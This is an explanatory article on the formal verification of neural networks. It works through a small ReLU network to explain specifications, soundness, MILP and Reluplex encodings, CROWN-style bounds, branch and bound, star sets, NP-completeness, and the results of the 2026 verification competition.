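# Formal verification of neural networks and the role of exact representations in safety certification

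## What does it mean to verify a neural network formally?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region, or finding an input for which the property fails. The approach comes from the study of ordinary software. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and outputs the factorial of its input. Engineers have since proved properties of processors, compilers and operating-system kernels. Work on verifying neural networks accelerated in the late 2010s, motivated by their use in vehicle control, medical diagnosis and avionics, where a wrong output can kill people.

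### The network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and computes another list, such as one score for each label in a set. It is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function here is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, a single layer could replace all the others, because combining weighted sums only gives another weighted sum. With ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

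Training sets a neural network's weights and constants, which stay fixed afterward. The trained network is therefore a mathematical function, with one output for each input. Verification starts from this function and does not use the training data or the training procedure.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

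- a = x1 + x2 − 1
- b = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

At the input (0.2, 0.4), a is −0.4 and b is −0.2, so both ReLUs output zero and y = 0. At (0.9, 0.3), a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, which gives y = 0.8. At (1, 0), a is 0 and b is 1, so y = 1. Networks used in practice have the same components, but with thousands or millions of units instead of two.

### Properties and specifications

A property is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output in a given set. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as an implication: if x lies in D_in (the precondition), then f(x) lies in D_out (the postcondition). For the small network, the property is that if x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, then y ≤ 1.2. A property of this kind does not describe how the network computes its output.

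The most studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x0, with radius ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of x0 the same label as x0. A common measure of distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image with ε = 0.1, each pixel may become brighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

The small network illustrates this if an alarm goes off whenever y exceeds 0.5. At (0.2, 0.4) the alarm is silent. With ε = 0.1, x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 is between 0.3 and 0.5, so neither a nor b can be positive, y is always 0 and the decision is robust. With ε = 0.4 the decision is not robust, because the allowed range includes the input (0.6, 0), which gives y = 0.6. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI* (2023), use the term maximal safe radius for the largest radius that leaves the decision unchanged, which is 0.35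 here.

Robustness is a weak requirement. It concerns one neighbourhood, so proving it for one image does not prove it for any other, and a network that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere. Other properties are based on knowledge of the task. Albarghouthi gives an example for an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

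A specification is the full list of properties that a component is required to have. Turing could specify his program completely because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition of a picture of a cat, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people train networks for such tasks. A specification for these tasks can only list things that should or should not happen, and the list may be incomplete. For example, the property y ≤ 1.2 would also hold for a useless network that always outputs zero. Albarghouthi and others argue that writing the specification is harder than verifying that a network meets it.

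### Why testing is not proof

The three outputs computed above, 0, 0.8 and 1, are all below 1.2, so the network passed three tests. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts a test, which checks only one input, with a proof, which covers every input in the region.

More tests do not close the gap. Take a grid on which each input runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and the small network passes at all of them. Now consider a second network, made from the first by adding three more ReLUs:

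y′ = y + 1000 × [ReLU(x1 − 0.502) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 0.505) + ReLU(x1 − 0.508)]

The added term is zero except where x1 lies between 0.502 and 0.508, and it reaches 3 at x1 = 0.505. No grid point falls in that strip, so the two networks agree on all 10,201 tests. But the second network outputs 3.505 at (0.505, 0), which badly violates the property. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Random sampling has a milder form of the same weakness, because a long run of passes is good evidence that violations are rare but not that there are none.

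Tests can form part of a proof if someone also shows how much the output can change between neighbouring test points, but this must be shown from the network's weights, not the observed outputs. Exhaustive testing is also possible in principle, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Manino and colleagues used it to establish the right answers for individual activation functions, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The usual 32-bit format has about 1.07 billion numbers from 0 to 1, so the small network with two inputs has more than 10^18 possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion tests a second would take about 36 years. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs.

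### Counterexamples, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. In practice it searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the property. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. In the small network, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so it would be a counterexample to the property y ≤ 0.9. The property y ≤ 1.2 holds but has not yet been proved here. The next section describes methods for finding a proof.

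An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, unless the verifier also produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they work with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. If none of the allowed behaviours violates the property, the property is proved. If one does, the violation may be an artefact of the relaxation, so the tool has to return "unknown". According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, an incomplete method avoids the exponential search that a complete one may need in the worst case, but can give inconclusive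 answers.

Soundness is the essential requirement for safety. A tool that always returned "unknown" would be useless, but it would be sound and would mislead nobody. "Complete" sometimes has a weaker meaning in the literature. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples for a limited time and returns "true" if it finds none is complete, even though it only tests the network.

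### Certification

Certification is an authority's acceptance, on documented evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), since repealed, defined it for aviation as any form of recognition that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements. *Aircraft certification*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the process for a new aircraft type. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which requirements apply. The manufacturer then proposes how to demonstrate compliance with each one and carries out the analyses, simulations, and ground and flight tests. The agency examines this evidence, in more or less detail depending on the risk, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied. A proved property of a neural network could be part of this evidence,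 but it is not itself a certificate. Machine-learning researchers often use "certification" for the proof alone. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, for example, use it to mean a mathematical guarantee about a network's individual decisions.

### The files: ONNX and VNN-LIB

A verifier needs the network and the property in a format it can read. Before 2020, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, each tool had its own format. The standard formats are now ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses both. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

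An ONNX file holds a graph of operations together with the trained weights. For the small network the graph would have a matrix multiplication and an addition to produce a and b, a ReLU step, and a final sum. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like. In version 2.0 of the language, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the query for the small network reads as follows, after an opening line that gives the version:

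```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.2))
```

Indices start from zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The last line, y > 1.2, is the negation of the property. If some input satisfies all the assertions, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

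This file deliberately omits the network. Roy and colleagues explain that the separation lets a tool work directly on the deployed model file, rather than on a copy rewritten in logical notation that might differ from it. But the meaning of the query then depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of exactly what each file computes. The ONNX specification leaves open how a program should carry out the operations. The word "real" in the query reflects the same difficulty, since the query's author uses it to let the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed program will round.

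### Three meanings of "exact representation"

A verifier's proof is only as good as the match between the network it analyzes and the system that will run. People therefore ask for an "exact representation" of the network, which can mean three different things.

An **exact encoding** is a set of logical or arithmetic constraints with exactly the same solutions as the network's equations over the real numbers. A ReLU with input s and output z becomes an either/or statement: either s ≤ 0 and z = 0, or s ≥ 0 and z = s. For the small network, the constraints are one such statement for each of a and b, plus the network's three equations. They hold for given values of x1, x2 and y exactly when y is the network's output for x1 and x2. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that a variable restricted to 0 or 1, together with a few inequalities, also encodes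 the either/or statement exactly when valid bounds on s are available. A solver can use an exact encoding to reason about all inputs at once and, unlike a relaxation, the encoding neither adds nor removes solutions.

An **explicit form** is the function written out so that it can be read piece by piece, either as a list of regions with a formula for each or as an equivalent circuit or decision diagram. Each input has an activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are active and which output zero. Inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region, where the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. For instance, where both ReLUs of the small network are active, y = (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 − 1, which does not depend on x2. With N ReLUs there are 2^N conceivable patterns, so the list of regions can be vastly longer than the network.

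An **execution-level description** fixes the number formats, the order of operations and the rounding, which together determine the running program's outputs. These details matter because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits, so the order of operations can change the output. For example, two programs can both implement the formula a = x1 + x2 − 1 in the 32-bit format and give different results when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^−30, roughly a billionth. A program that adds x1 and x2 first rounds the sum to 1 and gets a = 0, while a program that subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2 gets a = 2^−30. An execution-level description is meant to tie the evidence about a model to the program on the target machine. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 has a related document, the Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD), an unambiguous description of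 the trained model from which engineers build the deployed version. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of detail for the MLMD, from pure mathematical notation down to the assignment of each operation to the hardware.

An exact encoding and an explicit form both describe the function on real numbers, and even when either is correct, the running program can behave slightly differently. Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number function, and practically sound only if they hold for the network as deployed.

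## How do verification tools prove a property?

To prove that the small network never outputs more than 1.2, a verifier has to show that no input in the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1 produces a larger output. This is hard because of the ReLUs. If the state of each ReLU were known, the network would be a single linear formula, and finding its largest value would be a linear program, which means maximizing a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, often with a method called simplex. But the states have to be considered in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Two ReLUs have four, while the 300 ReLUs in each network of the ACAS Xu prototype have about 2 × 10^90. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers often use as a test case. Verification methods differ mainly in how they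 avoid going through all the combinations.

### Encoding the network exactly

One approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and this is enough to express a ReLU. Write p for ReLU(a) and q for ReLU(b), and add a variable d that must be 0 or 1. On the square, a lies between −1 and 1, so the constraints that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give for a ReLU become:

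- p ≥ 0
- p ≥ a
- p ≤ d
- p ≤ a + 1 − d

In the active state, d = 1, so p ≥ a and p ≤ a + 1 − d force p = a, and a cannot be negative because p ≥ 0. In the inactive state, d = 0, so p ≥ 0 and p ≤ d force p = 0, and a cannot be positive because p ≥ a. Four more constraints and another 0/1 variable do the same for q and b. The program also contains the equations for a, b and y, the limits on x1 and x2, and the condition y ≥ 1.2. If the solver reports that all these constraints together have no solution, the property holds.

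The constant 1 in the last two constraints comes from the bounds on a. Any valid bounds give an exact encoding, but loose bounds make it slow to solve. A solver typically starts by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2p ≤ a + 1, so y can be at most 1.5. With bounds of −100 and 100, the sum would be 2p ≤ a + 100, and y could be as large as 100.5. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe MIPVerify, a tool that starts with bounds that are quick to compute and tightens them only where this can still improve the program. The encoding needs finite bounds, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these are guaranteed to exist in general only if the specification limits every input.

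### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers are another kind of general-purpose solver, and they work on logical formulas about arithmetic. They accept a ReLU directly as an either/or statement, but then have to work through the cases, up to 2^n of them for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this growth occurs in practice as well as in theory, and presents an algorithm that postpones splitting into cases.

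Their starting point was simplex, which keeps a trial value for every variable. It repairs values that are out of bounds, one at a time, while keeping all the linear equations true. Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") treats the input and the output of a ReLU as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose the query is whether the small network can reach y ≥ 0.95, which would refute the property y ≤ 0.9. One possible run starts with x1, x2, b, p, q and y all at 0, and a at −1:

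1. The value of y is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.95. Because y = p + q, it also raises q to 0.95.
2. The linear constraints now hold, but q = 0.95 is not the ReLU of b = 0. The algorithm raises b to 0.95.
3. Because b = x1 − x2, it raises x1 to 0.95. This changes a to −0.05, which agrees with p = 0.

Everything now fits, and the input (0.95, 0) is a counterexample. The run did not have to consider separate cases for either ReLU.

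Sometimes the repairs repeat without making progress. If the algorithm has tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues found this threshold by experiment. In the worst case the algorithm splits every ReLU, which leaves only linear programs, so the method is complete.

Reluplex also tightens bounds during its search, which can show whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. For example, to check the property y ≤ 1.2, assume that some input gives y ≥ 1.2. Since b is at most 1, so is q, and p = y − q must be at least 0.2. The ReLU of a is therefore active. The same reasoning, with p and q exchanged, shows that the ReLU of b is active. But then y = a + b = 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. This contradicts the assumption, so no counterexample exists. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and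 colleagues found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds were often enough to fix the state of all the others.

They compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of these networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, solved three within a second each and timed out on the rest. Of four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast the tools find an input that satisfies a query, not how fast they prove that none exists. It probably also understates Gurobi's performance, because the encoding used a very large constant where tight bounds would have helped.

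Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a from-scratch reimplementation of the Reluplex procedure, with its own engine for solving linear programs.

### Interval and linear bounds

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to compute an upper bound on y directly and check whether it is below 1.2. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. On the square, a and b both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.2. a reaches 1 only at the input (1, 1) and b reaches 1 only at (1, 0), but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if one input could produce both.

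Linear bounds avoid some of this loss by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. It also lies on or above the lines 0 and z. The three lines enclose a triangle, and replacing the ReLU with this triangle is called the triangle relaxation. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For the small network, the upper lines give

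y ≤ (a + 1)/2 + (b + 1)/2 = x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

The result is below 2 because the x2 in a cancels the −x2 in b. It is still above 1.2, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". At the input (1, 0.5), for example, a and b are both 0.5, and the relaxation allows each ReLU to output 0.75, for a total of 1.5, while the network itself outputs 1.

Only some ReLUs need a relaxation. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call a ReLU stable if the bounds on its input do not cross zero. A stable ReLU is either always active or always inactive on the region, so one linear formula describes it exactly. Near the input (0.2, 0.4), with ε = 0.1, both ReLUs of the small network are stable and inactive, and interval arithmetic alone proves that the alarm stays silent. In deeper networks, each unstable ReLU adds some error, and the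 error grows from layer to layer because loose bounds in one layer widen the intervals in the next, which makes more ReLUs unstable and the triangles larger.

The bounds only need to be tight enough to prove the property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, y1 and y2, where the property is y1 ≥ y2. Linear bounds place y1 between 0 and 7, although its true maximum is 6. The property still follows, because y1 is at least 0 and the bounds place y2 at or below 0. The exact encoding of the same problem uses three 0/1 variables and gives the same answer.

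### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each. This is called branch and bound, and most modern complete verifiers use some form of it. For the small network, a first split on the sign of a gives two cases:

- If a ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) is exactly 0 and y ≤ (b + 1)/2 ≤ 1. This case is finished.
- If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) is exactly a and y ≤ a + (b + 1)/2 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5. At the input (1, 1) this bound is still 1.5, so the case stays open.

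Splitting the open case on the sign of b removes the remaining relaxation:

- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 1.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x1 − 1 ≤ 1.

The upper bound on y is now below 1.2 in every case, which proves the property. The cases form a tree with three leaves, although there are four combinations of ReLU states, because the case a ≤ 0 did not need a split on b. The proof also shows that y ≤ 1, and the input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so 1 is the maximum.

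In a larger network the tree can be very deep, so it matters how much of it the verifier can cut off early. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes at each node. If the bounds exclude a violation, the verifier drops the node and everything below it. If it finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise it splits another ReLU. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU on a branch, only a linear program is left, so the search always ends with an answer. Reluplex also fits this description, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note, and it chooses which ReLU to split by counting failed repairs.

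Which ReLU is split affects the size of the tree. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching also computes actual bounds for the few most promising candidates before choosing.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the square at x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.75, the intervals for a and b shrink, and so do the triangles. The linear bound on y is then 2/3 in the left strip, 0.9 in the middle and exactly 1.2 in the right one, which again proves the property with three cases. This works well with only a few inputs, but when there are hundreds of pixels, halving the ranges of a handful barely changes the bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that the French tool PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

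### CROWN and its extensions

Branch and bound needs bounds for thousands of subproblems, so each bound must be fast to compute. Older tools solved a linear program for each one. CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds, instead uses a series of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors carry out quickly.

CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs and replaces each unstable ReLU with a line. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the line above the ReLU if the weight is positive and a line below it if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed these ReLUs, which gives a formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear formula is largest on a box when each input with a positive coefficient takes its highest value and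 each input with a negative coefficient takes its lowest. The small network has only one hidden layer, so CROWN needs only the calculation that gave x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

The upper line is fixed by the bounds on z, but there is a choice of lower lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). Suppose that the alarm, which goes off when y exceeds 0.5, must always go off if x1 ≥ 0.8. In that region a and b both range from −0.2 to 1, so both ReLUs are unstable. With the same α for each,

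y ≥ αa + αb = α(2x1 − 1) ≥ 0.6α

With α = 0, the bound is 0, which is too weak to prove the property. With α = 1, it is 0.6, which is enough. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them step by step to improve the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof is sound even if the search stops early.

Neither CROWN nor α-CROWN makes full use of a split. Once a verifier has assumed a ≤ 0, both can replace ReLU(a) with 0, but they still compute bounds over the whole square, including the half where a is positive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with an extra multiplier, β, for each split. To see the effect, add to the small network a third ReLU with input c = x1 + x2 − 1.5. Where a ≤ 0, x1 + x2 is at most 1, so c is at most −0.5 and the new ReLU is inactive. Over the whole square, however, c can be as large as 0.5.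 Since a ≤ 0, the quantity −βa cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0, and therefore

c ≤ c − βa = (1 − β)(x1 + x2) − 1.5 + β

With β = 0, the right-hand side can reach 0.5, as before. With β = 1, x1 and x2 drop out and the bound is −0.5, which determines the ReLU's state. With β = 2, the bound is 0.5 again, no better than the original. As with α, the tool improves β by gradient ascent, and every permitted value gives a sound bound.

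The multipliers can also be used to detect impossible combinations. No input has both a ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0, because x1 + x2 cannot be both at most 1 and at least 1.5. If a search tree contains this case, β-CROWN can add β(c − a), which equals −0.5β, to any upper bound on the output. As β grows, the bound falls without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so a search based on it needs a linear-programming solver to be complete. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete without such a solver. They also prove that, for fixed bounds on the earlier layers, the best α and β give the same result as the linear program. Their method can also tune the earlier bounds, and then it often gives a tighter bound than the linear program.

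Experiments with β-CROWN show that its speed comes from computing bounds thousands of times faster than an older verifier based on linear programs. Both were tested on 100 robustness properties of a small network that classifies colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 branches and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN took 118 seconds, examined about 208,000 branches and ran out of time on 3%. Part of the difference is hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

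A verification tool can reuse an impossible combination in later queries. If a ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0 cannot both hold on the square, they cannot both hold on any smaller region inside it. Elsaleh and colleagues added a memory for such conflicts to Marabou. When a user runs a series of increasingly narrow queries on one network, for instance to find the largest radius at which it is robust, Marabou skips the combinations it has already ruled out. This made it up to 1.9 times as fast.

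### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools pass a whole set of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the output set contains a violation. The shape of the set determines how much compute the analysis needs and how precise it is. Intervals produce boxes, which need little compute but don't record how the values depend on one another.

A zonotope keeps these connections by writing each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the small network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2. This makes a = 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 and b = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2, with no loss of precision. An unstable ReLU does not fit this form, so the tool encloses it in a band with parallel sides, here between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, and uses a new variable for the position within the band. The output is then

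y = 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.25e3 + 0.25e4

which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The upper end is the same as with the triangle. The lower end is worse than what plain intervals give, because a band with parallel sides has to include negative values that no ReLU can output. In return, zonotopes are easy to process in large batches on a graphics processor. PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, both rely on them.

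A star set has the same form, but its variables can be constrained by any linear inequalities, not just limits of −1 and 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains why this form suits ReLU networks. A layer's weighted sums change only the star's coefficients, and restricting the star to one activation pattern only adds inequalities. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, reports that this makes star sets much faster than general polyhedra, which can describe the same shapes.

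In exact analysis, each unstable ReLU cuts a star in two. The small network starts with one star, the input square, and ends with four:

| Case | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 1 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2x1 − 1 | 0 to 1 |

Together, the output sets cover exactly the range from 0 to 1. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) notes that the number of output sets equals the number of linear regions. The method therefore requires more computation than branch and bound, which could stop at three cases. But if a property fails, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one.

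Approximate analysis keeps a single star and encloses each unstable ReLU in its triangle. For the small network this gives outputs from 0 to 1.5. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes another option in NNV, the relaxed star, which has a parameter for how much extra looseness to allow and is the same as the approximate star when that parameter is zero. All three versions are sound, but only the exact one is complete, and it is often infeasible for very large networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on the ACAS Xu networks, exact star analysis was on average almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex, and approximate analysis about 118 times as fast. These figures are old, and the approximate method gains its speed by accepting some "unknown" answers.

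### Why no method is fast on every network

Complete methods can take exponential time. The problem they solve is NP-complete, which is a reason to think this is unavoidable. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, which is the conjecture that P differs from NP.

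A verification query asks whether some real-valued input satisfies one list of linear inequalities while the network's output satisfies a second list, which describes a violation. Answering this query for ReLU networks with rational weights is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

One half of the NP-completeness proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the short proof that a property fails, since running the network on it checks it. They did not show that, whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Given the pattern, a linear program can check whether a matching counterexample exists. Their argument also implies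 that if any counterexample exists, a short one does too.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. An example is (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C). To turn a formula into a network, represent true as 1 and false as 0, and build it from these parts:

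- "not A" becomes 1 − A.
- "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The clause outputs are added up. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.
- Each input v gets a check, ReLU(1/2 − v) + ReLU(v − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only when v is 0 or 1.

In the example, the verification query is whether some input makes the sum equal to 2 and all three checks equal to zero. The input A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 does, and it also satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for such queries would therefore be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

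The original proof has an error in how it checks the inputs. Katz and colleagues used a different check, meant to admit only values close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that it admits every value from 0 to 1. Setting all the variables to 1/2 would then make every clause output 1, whether or not the formula has a solution.

Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses this construction to convert 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks. It is known in advance which half of the formulas have solutions, so a wrong answer exposes a bug in the verifier.

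Sälzer and Lange prove that the verification problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easier. A network with at most k ReLUs can be verified with 2^k linear programs, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k. In practice, only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region being checked, add cases. A large network can therefore be easy to verify on a small region and hard to verify on a big one.

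The theorem is about the worst case. Unless P equals NP, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks, but these may resemble the networks built in the proof to encode logic puzzles rather than any that training produces. The theorem doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as CROWN, which always runs in polynomial time. It does suggest that a verifier's two possible answers are not equally easy to check, because a counterexample is always short, while a proof that none exists may have to be enormous.

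### Trading precision for speed

No method is both complete and always fast, so designers of verification tools have to choose how to use computing time. Wang and colleagues compared several options on a small network for handwritten digits, trained to resist attacks. They measured the share of 200 test images that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. CROWN alone proved 1% in a tenth of a second per image. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle, proved 43.4% but needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5% in about 21 seconds per image. At most 76.5% could have been proved, because attacks succeeded on the others. In this experiment, many rough calculations on small subproblems proved more images robust, in far less time, than one precise calculation on the whole region.

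Current tools usually try the faster methods first. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV began each problem in the 2026 competition by running the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried relaxed star sets, then a tighter approximation, and finally exact analysis where possible, until it had an answer or ran out of time. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, combines the bounds described above with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it also passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. SuperSimple is deliberately minimal. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these don't settle the problem. Its developer entered it partly to find out how many of the competition's problems need more than these methods.

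## How large a network can be verified today?

In 2026, verifiers proved properties of networks with between 275 and 138 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). They also failed on many problems involving networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Whether a network can be verified depends less on its size than on the region of inputs and the property being checked, how the network was trained, and the kinds of operation it contains.

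### The 2026 competition

The broadest measurement comes from VNN-COMP 2026, whose results Ladner and colleagues published in November. Thirteen tools took part, compared with seven in the previous year's ranking (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The organizers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with a single graphics processor. The regular track had 3,373 problems, called instances, in 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants. Time limits averaged about 140 seconds per instance. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which meant a benchmark with 12 instances counted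 as much as one with 1,080.

| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, and also all 245 in a smaller extended track. Vibecheck, in second place, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the methods in the previous section, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

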